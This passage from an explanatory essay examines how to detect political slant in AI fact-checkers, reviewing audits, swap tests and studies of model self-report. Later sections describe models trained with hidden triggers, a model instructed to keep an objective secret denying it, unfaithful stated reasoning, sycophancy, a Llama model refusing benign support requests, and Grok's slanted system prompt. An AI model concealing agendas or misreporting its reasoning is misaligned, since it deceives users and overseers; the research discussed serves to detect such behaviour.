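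A study of real accounts found a much smaller effect. Just before the November 2026 midterms, Princeton researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states send election questions from their own accounts, with memory of past conversations on and off. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) reports, as a preliminary result, that memory moved answers towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation, or roughly a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only two of 576 answers to requests for voting advice.

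Some changes were larger than the average. With memory off, ChatGPT gave one Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy an answer that the AI judges rated neutral. With memory on, it recommended the Democratic candidate, and the judges gave that answer the most Democratic rating possible. An audit through a developer interface would miss this change because the model would have no past conversations to draw on.

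### Is following the experts a slant?

Even a perfect measurement of a model's position wouldn't show whether that position is a fault. The Decoder objects that some right-leaning positions in The Post's test conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, and that demanding balance would therefore mean treating facts as opinions. On climate change and vaccines, a model that reports the evidence accurately will sound liberal to many Americans. Röttger and colleagues cite research in which training models to be truthful tended to produce a left lean, and say their own results can't rule out this kind of explanation.

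Party positions also change. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence against tariffs, so a model that repeats it today would seem to have shifted left even if its answer stayed the same. US federal policy now calls for AI tools to be "neutral, nonpartisan", but an answer that meets that description can stop meeting it when the parties change their positions.

The opposing argument is that evidence settles few of the questions in these audits. Hall points out that for most political questions "you have to take the facts, and then you have to add your values". Researchers can estimate how many murders the death penalty prevents, but whether the state should execute murderers also depends on values. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro still gave answers against the death penalty, although most Americans have supported it for decades. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall chose mainly questions of this kind,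 and many Democrats also saw a left lean in the answers, so it is harder to blame the result on conservatives mistaking facts for bias.

Some scholars reject neutrality as a goal. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told The Post that it is "only one of the values that we actually care about" and worries more about harm to vulnerable people. Others argue that a middle position tends to help whichever side is already stronger. Gemini's argument for military conquest shows what can happen when a model presents two sides of every issue.

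A fact-checker is slanted if it presents one side's values as if the evidence had established them, or if it defers to experts only when they agree with one side. Accurately reporting strong evidence isn't a slant, even if the evidence hurts one party more often. An audit could detect selective deference to experts by choosing questions where expert opinion helps different parties. For example, most economists reject the claim that tax cuts pay for themselves, which is more popular on the right, and the claim that rent control makes housing more affordable, which is more popular on the left. If a model calls the first claim false and the second "complicated", expert consensus doesn't explain the difference.

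## Do AI fact-checkers judge the two sides' claims by the same standard?

A model's opinions don't necessarily bias its verdicts. A model that opposes the death penalty can still report murder rates accurately, even when they help the other side's case. But a model with balanced opinions could give slanted verdicts if its searches mostly turned up one side's sources.

Opinions are most likely to affect verdicts when the evidence is weak. Suppose a model initially gives a typical claim from side A a 40% chance of being true and one from side B a 60% chance. By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing some evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much likelier that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If the evidence is 20 times likelier, the probabilities rise to 93% for A's claim and 97% for B's, and the model would call both true. If it is only 1.5 times likelier,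 they rise to 50% and 69%, so the model might call A's claim unverifiable and B's probably true. Language models don't do this calculation explicitly, but a test made up of easy claims could miss a slant that appears on hard ones.

### The same fact in different words

One way to test an AI fact-checker's verdicts is to change a word in a claim without changing the fact it states. Jakob, Harbecke and colleagues (2025) did this in *PolBiX* with German claims from news articles, tweets and fact-checks. They replaced a noun with a kinder or harsher term for the same thing, such as "mandatory contributions" for "social contributions", and kept the 930 pairs that two people agreed stated the same fact. Five annotators marked whether the new word moved the claim to the political left or right, and whether either word was judgemental, like "dirt slingers" for coal power plants. Six models then judged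 each version true or false.

Judgemental wording mattered far more than political direction. The researchers ran 33 statistical tests, covering social claims, economic claims and the two combined. A judgemental replacement made a "true" verdict less likely in 32 of them. Political direction made a detectable difference in six, all involving three of the models, and it didn't always favour the same side:

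- Llama 4 Maverick favoured left-leaning wording.
- OpenAI's o4-mini favoured left-leaning wording on social topics and right-leaning wording on economic ones.
- Llama 3.3 70B favoured left-leaning wording overall, but when the prompt asked it to be objective, it favoured right-leaning wording on economic claims.

This is only mildly reassuring about political slant. The annotators often disagreed about which way a word leaned. Their agreement scored 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and labels that noisy would make a real political effect harder to detect. Most of the annotators were also on the economic left. Jakob and colleagues warn against concluding that the models have no political bias.

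The penalty for harsh words could also bias the checker against whichever side uses them more. Suppose a judgemental word lowers the chance of a "true" verdict by 10 percentage points, and 40% of side A's claims contain one, compared with 20% of side B's. A's claims would then be rated "true" two percentage points less often than B's, even if both sides were equally accurate and the checker was reacting to tone rather than to which side made the claim.

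The models differed from one another by much more than that. GPT-4o mini called the original claims true 76% of the time and o4-mini only 27% of the time, although about 62% of the claims were labeled "true". Most of the claims with that label came from respected news outlets, often as single sentences that would be hard to check out of context. Even so, o4-mini must have rejected a large share of true claims from both sides.

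### When the model knows who is speaking

A fact-checker usually sees who made a claim, and on X every post has an author. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether the author changes a model's judgement. Four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and one from the French company Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. One condition gave no author, and the others attributed the statement to a person, to someone from China, France or the United States, or to an AI model.

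When no author was named, agreement among the four models was mostly above 90%, whichever model had written the statement. In *AI evaluates texts without bias*, AlphaGalileo's announcement of the study in Science Advances, Spitale concludes that "there is no LLM war of ideologies." This goes a little too far, because the models were rating statements that they or similar models had written, and four models with the same slant would also agree with one another.

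Naming an author changed the ratings, most of all when that author was "a person from China". On international politics, agreement fell by 24 points for DeepSeek, which is Chinese, and by 14 for Grok 2. It fell much less for Mistral (4.5 points) and o3-mini (2.6), and Mistral's drop could be due to chance.

Individual cases suggest that a model may mark a statement down because it doesn't fit the views the model associates with the speaker's nationality. DeepSeek rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from China", on the ground that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a case for universal public healthcare at 95% when it came from "a person" and 0% when it came from "a person from the USA".

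If party labels work the same way, a fact-checker would be too hard on a Republican who said a gun law had reduced deaths, or a Democrat who said one had failed. People often find such statements more credible, because the speaker has less reason to make them up. But Germani and Spitale varied nationality rather than party, and measured agreement with arguments instead of verdicts on facts. Their results are therefore a good reason to test party labels, but weak evidence of what the test would find.

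### Lopsided evidence and steady verdicts

A fact-checker could also pick up a slant while gathering evidence. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (Bakke and Heggelund, 2025) studied a system called HerO, which has a language model write imaginary fact-checking articles about a claim. It then searches a prepared collection for real documents that resemble those articles and gives a verdict based on what it finds. If the model writes one-sided articles, the system could retrieve one-sided evidence.

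The researchers ran 500 claims through several versions of the system. They told the model, a small Llama 3.1, to write articles supporting each claim in one version, refuting it in another and weighing both sides in a third. When asked for support, the model refused at least once on 94 claims. When asked for a refutation, it refused on only two. Some refusals were sensible, such as declining to argue that 5G causes COVID-19. But the model also refused to support a claim about leaked Trump administration documents that supposedly attacked the singer Billie Eilish, even though the only question was whether the documents existed.

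The instructions had a large effect on which documents the system retrieved but barely changed its verdicts. The supporting and refuting versions had only 42% of their combined documents in common. Asking for support raised the share of claims the system called "supported" from 28.4% to 32.4%, and the other two instructions changed the share of each verdict by less than a percentage point.

Bakke and Heggelund suggest that the last step may rely on a few key documents, or that different documents may say much the same thing. Either would reassure users, though the open web contains far more misleading material than a collection prepared for a fact-checking competition. A system can also become slanted without changing its verdict totals. If it wrongly rejected 20 more of side A's claims and wrongly accepted 20 more of side B's, the share of each verdict would not change. Detecting the slant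 would require sorting the claims by political side.

### Grok and Perplexity on real posts

Renault, Mosleh and Rand's *@Grok Is This True?* examines 1,671,841 English-language requests to fact-check real posts. Users sent the requests between February and September 2025 to two bots on X, Grok and one from the AI search company Perplexity. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the bots and mostly concerned politics, economics and current events.

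Users who asked Grok for a fact-check were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the opposite was true of Perplexity. This matters because the bots often disagreed. On posts that both had rated, they gave the same assessment 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one called a claim true and the other called it false. In the remaining third or so, they disagreed less sharply.

If the claims were clearly true or false, at least one bot was wrong each time the two flatly contradicted each other, so their error rates on these posts must add up to at least 13.6%. The contradictions would suggest a slant only if they ran in one direction, for example if Grok kept accepting Republican claims that Perplexity rejected. Posts that people put to both bots may be unusually contentious, so the bots could agree more often on ordinary ones.

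The researchers compared the bots with human fact-checkers on a sample of 100 posts. Grok's ratings matched the humans' 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%. The humans matched one another only 64.0% of the time, so it is fairer to compare the bots with that figure than with 100%. Grok fell about 10 points short of it and Perplexity about 6. Versions of Grok accessed through xAI's developer interface did better than the public bot, and their agreement with the humans was not significantly different from the humans' agreement with one another.

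In the study's survey experiment of 1,592 Americans, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to a fact-check when they knew it came from Grok. Naming Perplexity caused no such split. Grok's reputation therefore affects who listens to it, whether or not its verdicts justify that reputation.

Both bots were more likely to rate a post inaccurate if it came from a Republican-leaning account. People in both parties were also more likely to request checks on Republicans' posts. A Republican user could easily take these results as proof of a slant, especially since the audits of opinions mostly found a left lean.

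### Why unequal verdicts don't prove a slant

The share of a side's claims that a checker calls false depends on how many of the claims are false and on how the checker treats true and false ones. If a share *f* of the claims is false, and the checker catches a share *d* of the false ones and wrongly rejects a share *r* of the true ones, it will call a share *fd* + (1 − *f*)*r* of them false. Very different values of *f*, *d* and *r* can produce the same share. In this example, each side makes 100 claims and both checkers catch 80% of the false ones.

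| | False claims made | True claims wrongly rejected | Total "false" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even checker, side A | 40 | 6 of 60 | 38 |
| Even checker, side B | 20 | 8 of 80 | 24 |
| Slanted checker, side A | 30 | 14 of 70 | 38 |
| Slanted checker, side B | 30 | 0 of 70 | 24 |

The first checker rejects 10% of each side's true claims, while the second rejects 20% of side A's and none of side B's. Counting only "false" verdicts would not reveal this difference, because both checkers give 38 to A and 24 to B.

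Social media companies faced the same problem before chatbot companies did. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election. Trump supporters were 4.4 times as likely as Biden supporters to be suspended, according to Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing*. Trump supporters also shared many more links to untrustworthy sites. Suspending people for sharing such links would have affected Trump supporters more even if Twitter had ignored politics.

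The same explanation could account for the ratings by Grok and Perplexity. If Republican-leaning accounts post more false claims, a fact-checker that judges both sides by the same standard should rate more of their posts inaccurate. But this wouldn't show that Grok or Perplexity uses the same standard for both, because one side can post more false claims and also have more of its true claims wrongly rated inaccurate.

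### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Much of the evidence that Republicans share more misinformation relies on judgements by fact-checkers, journalists and academics. If those groups lean left, they may be more willing to call a Republican's claim false, and an AI fact-checker with the same bias would look accurate when measured against their judgements.

Mosleh and colleagues partly addressed this question by having different groups rate the trustworthiness of websites. Trump supporters still shared more links to untrustworthy sites when the raters were politically balanced groups of ordinary people, and even when every rater was a Republican. But a site's reputation is a crude guide to the accuracy of any one story, and most posts don't contain a link.

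Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, looked at individual posts instead, using Community Notes, which X displays only if people who usually disagree with each other rate them helpful. Republicans' posts drew 60% of the 218,382 notes proposed between January 2023 and June 2024, and 70% of the 19,569 that met that standard, or 2.3 for every one on a Democrat's post. The researchers found no sign that Republicans were posting more on X overall.

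The requirement for agreement made the imbalance larger. If Democrats had produced the imbalance by writing unfair notes about Republicans, the requirement should have reduced it. This is the best evidence I know of against the claim that left-leaning experts created the pattern.

Agreement among raters doesn't settle the matter, because it can filter out unfair notes but can't add missing ones. Suppose each party posts 100 misleading claims, and volunteers examine 80 of the Republicans' but only 40 of the Democrats'. Every resulting note could be fair, yet Republicans would get twice as many. The approval rates are some evidence against this kind of uneven scrutiny. Raters approved 10.4% of the notes on Republicans' posts and 6.8% of those on Democrats' posts. If volunteers had been combing through Republicans' posts for faults, they would probably have proposed more weak notes about them,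 which would have lowered the approval rate.

Community Notes may also be getting less useful as an independent standard for judging AI fact-checkers. In a working paper described by Indicator, Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou found that people wrote and rated fewer notes in the three months after Grok arrived on X. By January 2026, AI systems were writing about 18% of the notes that won approval. Comparing an AI fact-checker with notes that another AI wrote could hide a slant that both share.

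### Comparing errors on settled claims

A better test would use claims already known to be true or false. It would measure how often the checker rejects true claims and how often it accepts false ones, then compare both rates between the two sides. The claims should be settled by evidence both sides accept, such as a certified vote count or an undisputed official statistic. The two sets of claims should also be similar in age, difficulty and harshness of wording. Running the test with and without the speakers' names would show whether the checker was reacting to who made a claim.

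*Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025) comes fairly close to testing this. Its researchers asked models questions that assumed a falsehood about a German party, and recorded how often the models rejected it. When a GPT model firmly knew the right answer, it rejected 57% of the falsehoods about the far-right AfD and 52% of those about Die Linke, a party well to the left. The researchers interpreted GPT's readiness to reject claims about the AfD as political bias. But these two parties, at opposite ends of politics, had the highest rejection rates, which suggests that prominence or extreme positions may matter more than left and right. The falsehoods were about the parties and not necessarily made by them, so rejecting one could help or hurt the party.

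Tests of accuracy are much more common than tests that compare the two sides. In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked since 2007. The models had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings, from "True" to "Pants on Fire", or say they didn't have enough information.

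The researchers scored the models with macro F1. For each rating, this combines precision (how often the model is right when it gives that rating) with recall (the share of claims that should get that rating and do), using the formula 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall). It then averages the scores for the six ratings, so rare ratings count as much as common ones. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing would get about 0.17 if all six ratings were equally common.

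*AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*, from Stanford's Tech Impact and Policy Center, reports that standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3 at fact-checking without help. Built-in reasoning added only 0.06 on average. Web search helped OpenAI's models moderately, while Google's had trouble finding anything useful. When the researchers gave the models summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best score rose to 0.90, but the summaries included PolitiFact's verdict, so the models only had to pick the right article and copy the answer.

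These scores make the models look worse than most users would find them. The scoring treats calling a "Mostly True" claim "True" as just as wrong as calling it "Pants on Fire". DeVerna and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-3 got nearly 70% of PolitiFact claims right when it only had to choose between true and false. The 15 models also date from 2024 and early 2025. The newer GPT-5.1 did far better in He and colleagues' experiments, where it had live search and instructions to consult fact-checking sites.

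Newer models still make plenty of mistakes on breaking news. From February 2026, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact put neutrally worded questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing its own articles on the same claims. It found 39 major errors in five months. Many involved pictures. For example, ChatGPT, Grok and one Gemini model all said an AI-generated photograph of a broken window on a Ryanair flight was real.

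Some of the errors could be useful politically, but not all to the same side. Grok and a Gemini model mistook AI-generated videos of large Muslim crowds praying in London's streets for real footage, which would suit campaigners against immigration. Grok also mistook an AI-generated picture of a rally against the right-wing party Reform UK for a real photo, and wrongly denied that Reform had promised to keep free prescriptions in Wales.

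Full Fact didn't publish the total number of questions, so readers can't calculate an error rate from its 39 errors. It also tested claims it planned to write about, most of which were false or misleading, so the test can show little about how often a chatbot rejects true claims. OpenAI and Google objected that developer interfaces don't give the same results as their consumer products, and Google said its website consistently debunked the claims when Google repeated the test. They may be right about their own products, but in Renault, Mosleh and Rand's sample, Grok did worse as a public bot than through the developer interface.

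Chatbots did better in another test, when NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked them about false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and outperformed search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Stories that fact-checkers have already examined are probably easier for a chatbot than a picture that appeared that morning.

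The same bot can also give contradictory answers about one video. In June 2025, during the war between Israel and Iran, X users asked Grok hundreds of times about an AI-generated video of a wrecked airport. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* found that its answers sometimes changed within a minute. Before a Community Note appeared under the post, 31% of its replies confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. At that rate, if two people had asked separately, only one would have received that confirmation about 43% of the time (2 × 0.31 × 0.69). If one supported Israel and the other Iran, each might have thought Grok was taking sides.

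Ordinary errors make a slant harder to measure. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects side A's true claims more often than side B's, by five percentage points, and auditors want an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level. They need about 270 true claims from each side if the error rates are 7% and 2%, about 900 if they are 20% and 15%, and nearly 1,600 if they are 50% and 45%. PolitiFact's archive of about 25,000 claims might supply enough true ones, even though most are false or only partly true. But PolitiFact's journalists chose which claims to check, and one party's true claims may have been harder to judge than the other's.

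## What can users learn by testing an assistant themselves?

An auditor can test a checker on hundreds of settled claims, but a user's suspicion usually starts with one verdict that looks wrong. By Bayes' rule, that verdict proves little. Suppose a user thinks there is a 10% chance that a checker rates every claim from side A true. Otherwise, it is unbiased and gets 90% of claims right. The user asks about one of A's claims, and the checker rates it true.

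An honest checker accepts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, so if the reader gave the claim a probability *p* of being true, an honest checker would say "true" with probability *h* = 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). The slanted checker would always say "true". The reader's suspicion should become 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9*h*).

| Reader's earlier belief in the claim | Chance that an honest checker says "true" | Suspicion after one verdict | Suspicion after three |
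|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 86% |
| 80% | 74% | 13% | 22% |

The last column assumes "true" verdicts on three different claims from side A, all equally plausible to the reader. Both readers have reasoned correctly from the same verdicts, but only one is fairly sure that the checker is slanted, because they had different views of A's claims beforehand. Even though the first reader becomes more suspicious, they should also raise the claim's probability from 20% to 54% after one verdict, because the checker is still probably honest.

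In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) model a news market in which people who are unsure how good a source is rate it more highly when its reports match what they already expected. News companies can therefore build a reputation for quality by slanting their reports towards their customers' beliefs, even when this leaves everyone worse off. AI companies may face the same temptation, and a sycophantic assistant can tailor its answers to each customer.

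Their model predicts less bias when customers get independent evidence of the truth, and the example shows why such evidence is useful. Suppose both readers later learn from an undisputed record whether A's first claim was true. Their suspicion after that verdict should then be 11% if the claim was true and 53% if it was false, whatever they believed before. They now agree because they are judging the checker against the record instead of their own expectations.

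Without a record, people have to fall back on their own judgement, which can mislead them badly even if it is only slightly biased. *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources* (Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang, 2024) presents a model in which people learn which sources to trust by comparing each source's reports with their own reasoning, which they wrongly believe to be unbiased. A simplified version shows how this goes wrong. Suppose a reader's own conclusions have a correlation of 0.2 with the truth and 0.1 with the conservative position. A neutral source has a correlation of 0.8 with the truth. A partisan source has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth and 0.8 with the conservative position.

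The reader's conclusions then have a correlation of 0.16 with the neutral source (0.2 × 0.8) and 0.18 with the partisan one (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.8). The reader believes that only the truth could produce this agreement, so they divide both figures by 0.2. This gives an accuracy of 0.8 for the neutral source and 0.9 for the partisan one, and the reader therefore trusts the partisan source more, even though it is worse.

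Real people also judge sources by their own politics when the source has given them no information about its quality. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler (2024) asked people to estimate politically charged facts, choosing numbers they thought were equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw messages from sources of uncertain honesty, each saying that an estimate was too high or too low. Since people considered both equally likely, neither message should have changed their opinion of the source. But they tended to trust the messages that suited their politics, on subjects including crime, immigration and climate change.

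### How many claims a fair test needs

Settled claims solve the problem of the reader's own expectations, but a user would need a lot of them even to detect a gap twice as wide as the five points in the previous section's example. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 20% of side A's true claims and 10% of side B's. With the same 80% chance of detection and 5% significance level, the number of true claims needed from each side is roughly:

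(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 200

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. A user who found one settled true claim from each side every day would need more than six months, and by then the company would probably have changed the model. A much smaller test, with 20 claims from each side, is unreliable because there is about a one in four chance that the checker would reject no more of A's claims than of B's.

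Matched pairs, like those in Anthropic's swap test, can reduce the number of tests needed. If each side has a separate list of claims, one list may happen to be harder. A pair attributes the same claim to each side in turn, so its difficulty affects both answers. Suppose the checker wrongly rejects both versions in 8% of pairs, only A's version in 12% and only B's in 2%. The two error rates are still 20% and 10%, but about 110 pairs are enough. If the checker had the same error rates but never rejected only B's version, about 80 would be enough. Pairing saves nothing if the two answers are unrelated, which could happen if the checker's errors are mostly random.

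Users often don't know whether a claim is true, but they can still use this approach because changing only the speaker shouldn't change the verdict.

Only pairs with different verdicts help show which side the checker favours. If the checker is even-handed, each of these pairs is equally likely to favour either side, so six of them would all favour the same side only about 3% of the time (2 × ½⁶). If a party label turned the verdict against side A in half of all pairs, a user who tried 15 pairs would have about an 85% chance of finding at least six that favour the other side. A patient user could catch a slant that strong in an afternoon, but would probably miss a ten-point gap.

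### How to run a swap test

A user could test the assistant with the mayor's claim about burglaries by asking, "A Democratic mayor says burglaries fell by a tenth last year. Police recorded 2,000 the year before and 1,800 last year, but in June they changed how they count attempted burglaries. Is the mayor's claim true, false or unverifiable?" The user would then ask the same question with "Democratic" changed to "Republican".

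1. Write down the standard of proof before asking. The recorded fall is exactly a tenth, but the new counting method may explain part of it. One user might accept "true" with a caveat, while another might insist on "unverifiable". Both are reasonable, but someone who decides after reading the answers can easily excuse the one that suits them. Keep the standard out of the question, since a slant is most likely to show when the assistant has to choose its own.
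2. Change only the party. Put the evidence in the question and turn off web search if possible, because otherwise the assistant may look for a real mayor and find different facts for each version.
3. Ask each version in a new chat, with memory of earlier conversations turned off. An assistant that can see its first answer may simply make the second one match, and one with access to old chats may guess the user's politics.
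4. Ask each version several times, alternating between them, so that an update to the model doesn't affect only one.
5. Cover up the party names, or ask a friend to do it, and then compare the answers. Look at the verdict, how much more evidence the assistant asks for, how much it hedges and what it leaves out.

Suppose five attempts at each version gave these results:

| | Democratic mayor | Republican mayor |
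|---|---|---|
| Verdict "true" | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Verdict "unverifiable" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Asks for more evidence | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Mentions the counting change | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The uneven verdicts are weak evidence that the party matters, because chance alone would split eight "true" verdicts at least this unevenly 44% of the time. The caveat about the counting change is better evidence, since chance would produce a gap that large only about 5% of the time. But someone who compares four features has up to a one in five chance of finding at least one such gap in a checker that treats the parties alike, so it is safer to choose the main comparison in advance.

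The results alone don't show which mayor got the wrong treatment. A user who had decided that the counting change made the claim unverifiable should conclude that the assistant was too easy on the Democrat. A user who had decided that "true" was fair, with or without the caveat, would say it was too hard on the Republican.

All ten answers are also about one claim, so repeating the question shows how consistent the assistant is about burglaries in this city, but not how it treats Republicans in general. A user with time for only 30 questions would learn more about slant by asking about 15 different claims once in each version than by asking about one claim 15 times in each.

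### Changing who asks

A Democrat who runs this test might find that the assistant is kinder to Democratic mayors because it is slanted, or because it has guessed that this is what the user wants to hear. To separate slant from sycophancy, the user can keep the claim and speaker the same and change only the person asking. One version might begin "I'm a Democrat" and another "I'm a Republican". These could be the results across many claims:

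| | Democrats' claims called true | Republicans' claims called true | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat asks | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| A Republican asks | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

If sycophancy adds as much to the gap for a Democrat as it takes away for a Republican, the slant is the average of the two gaps, which is 20 points in the Democrats' favour. The effect of sycophancy is half the difference between the gaps, also 20 points. Neither user would have found this by asking only as themselves, because the Democrat would see a 40-point gap, twice the real slant, and the Republican would see no gap.

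Sycophancy may be stronger toward one political side than the other, so the test should also include a version with no introduction. A politically neutral introduction is another useful control. When Törnberg and Schimmel presented the asker as a university researcher, the models' answers hardly changed, which suggests that the shifts for partisan askers came from the stated politics and not from having an introduction.

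### Reading the results

If the gap favours the same party whoever asks, the assistant is applying different standards to the two parties' claims. This is a slant but not necessarily an agenda, because the model's training data may have included more about false claims by one party than the other, leading it to use the party label as a clue to whether a claim is true. If the gap reverses when the asker changes party, sycophancy is the better explanation. If answers to identical questions differ as much as answers to the two versions do, the user has learned only that the assistant is inconsistent, as Grok was about the video of the wrecked airport.

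A speaker swap tests only whether the assistant reacts to party labels, so finding no gap does not rule out a slant. Germani and Spitale found that naming an author's nationality can change a model's judgement, but a slant can also depend on the content of a claim. For example, a checker might reject most true claims that a gun law had failed, whichever party's politician made them. It would pass every speaker swap and still favour supporters of gun laws.

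To find that kind of slant, the user has to swap the content, for example by asking whether crime rose under a particular Democratic governor and then under a particular Republican one. But one such claim can be true and the other false, and sometimes both can't be true. If unemployment fell faster under the Democrat, then the claim that it fell faster under the Republican is false, and an assistant is right to give the two claims opposite verdicts.

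Mirrored claims can also differ in less obvious ways. Suppose two governors from different parties each take credit for a fall in unemployment from 5% to 4%. The first governor's state followed a national trend, while the second's improved when unemployment elsewhere was flat. A careful assistant would be more sceptical of the first governor, whichever party that was. The user needs to look up both claims and keep only pairs that are equally true and have similar evidence. The user's own politics can affect what they count as similar, so a gap in how the assistant treats mirrored claims is weaker evidence of bias than a gap on identical ones. It helps if someone from the other party agrees that the pairs are fair before seeing any answers.

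### Asking the assistant about its own bias

It would be much quicker to ask the assistant whether it is biased, and some experiments suggest that a model can describe tendencies it learned in training. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on examples that always favored the riskier option but never mentioned risk. When asked for one word to describe its attitude to risk, the model usually answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless". A version trained to take the safer option always answered "cautious".

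In another of their experiments, which is closer to a hidden agenda, the researchers trained models to steer conversations so that the user would say a particular word, such as "bark", without the model saying it first. When they asked the models to pick out that word from a list of 100, the models scored above 0.9, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers mentioned in the question that the models had a target word, while someone who suspects an AI fact-checker doesn't know whether it has an agenda.

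A third experiment tested that harder case. Betley and colleagues trained some models to pursue one word or another depending on a code in the user's message, then asked them whether their behaviour depended in an unusual way on some feature of the message. On average, these models gave "yes" a probability of 0.95, but models trained on the same conversations with codes that made no difference gave it 0.75. If a slanted and an honest checker said "yes" at those rates, a reader who saw a 10% chance that a checker was slanted should raise that to only 12% after a "yes". The models also couldn't say what the code was. Similarly, a fact-checker that was harsh only when a certain party's name appeared might report that its behaviour depended on something unusual without being able to name the party.

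These models had learned one strong habit from a narrow set of examples, but ordinary tendencies seem much harder for a model to report. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) measured how 12 models behaved in nine tests, including ones for sycophancy and demographic bias, and asked each model to predict its own results. The average correlation between prediction and behaviour was 0.04, or almost none. It was 0.03 for sycophancy and −0.11 for demographic bias.

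Letting the models see the exact test questions raised the average correlation to 0.24. But asking what "capable AI agents in general" would do worked just as well (0.28), so the models seemed to be describing AI assistants as a group. They also judged themselves too favorably, predicting rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general on tests where a high rate would be harmful. None of the nine tests measured political slant, but an assistant's assurance that it is neutral could easily have the same two faults.

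Blandfort and Pawar's suggested explanation is that a model can have information about the answer it is producing, but a rate across many situations isn't present in any single answer. This applies especially well to slant, because slant is such a rate and an assistant in a new chat has no record of the thousands of verdicts it has given other people. When the researchers gave models their own past results, it helped a little, but the models had no special advantage in reading them. Their predictions correlated with their behaviour at 0.19, compared with 0.28 for a separate model that read the same results.

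Further training might make self-reports more reliable. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) found that models trained for long enough on a set of decisions could begin to describe their preferences accurately without any training in self-description. Other models gave unfaithful reports. The researchers could distinguish accurate models from unfaithful ones by checking whether a model used similar internal processing to make its decisions and to describe them, but users of a commercial assistant can't see its internal processing.

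### False confessions and false denials

An assistant may confess to an agenda because of how the user asks. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) re-examined experiments in which models appeared to detect researchers tampering with their internal activity. It added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards an idea. Four models often reported tampering in those trials too, even after being told to distinguish tampering from the effects of the prompt. The models seemed to detect something unusual without being able to identify its source. A leading question about bias might have a similar effect, and sycophancy is another reason a model might agree with the accusation.

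Asking why the assistant reached a verdict is no more reliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a research survey, describes an experiment in which the right answer to every example question was listed first. The models copied the pattern, then usually gave other reasons for their choices. In other work, models used hints that researchers had planted in the prompt but mentioned them in their written reasoning less than half the time. An assistant could likewise cite crime statistics to explain a verdict that would have been different if the speaker had belonged to another party.

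An assistant may also deny having an agenda because it was instructed or trained to do so. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) found that a standard GPT-4.1 model instructed to keep an objective secret denied having one when asked. Betley and colleagues point out that a malicious developer could train a model to withhold accurate descriptions of its own behaviour.

An assistant's account of its own instructions needs independent confirmation before users can rely on it, as Grok's history shows. In February 2025, X users found an instruction in Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI had left the prompt open for users to read, and Fortune (2025) reports that co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed an employee who hadn't asked for approval. This is strong evidence of a slanted instruction because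 it doesn't depend on Grok's account of itself.

During the "white genocide" episode that May, Grok gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci what it said was the text of a change to its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warns against trusting it. In August, after X briefly suspended Grok's account, the bot gave users conflicting explanations, according to *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims*. It also accused Musk of censorship. Musk replied that Grok "doesn't actually know why it was suspended", VICE reports. Musk had an interest in saying so, but Grok's conflicting explanations gave readers little reason to believe it over him. An assistant's explanation of its own behavior can suggest where to look, such as in a published prompt, but users still have to find the evidence there.

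### Having the assistant mark its own answer

Users may learn more by asking an assistant to judge a single answer than by asking about its motives. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studied two Qwen3 models from China, whose training leads them to give false answers on subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. This is one of the clearest available examples of an agenda that affects factual answers.

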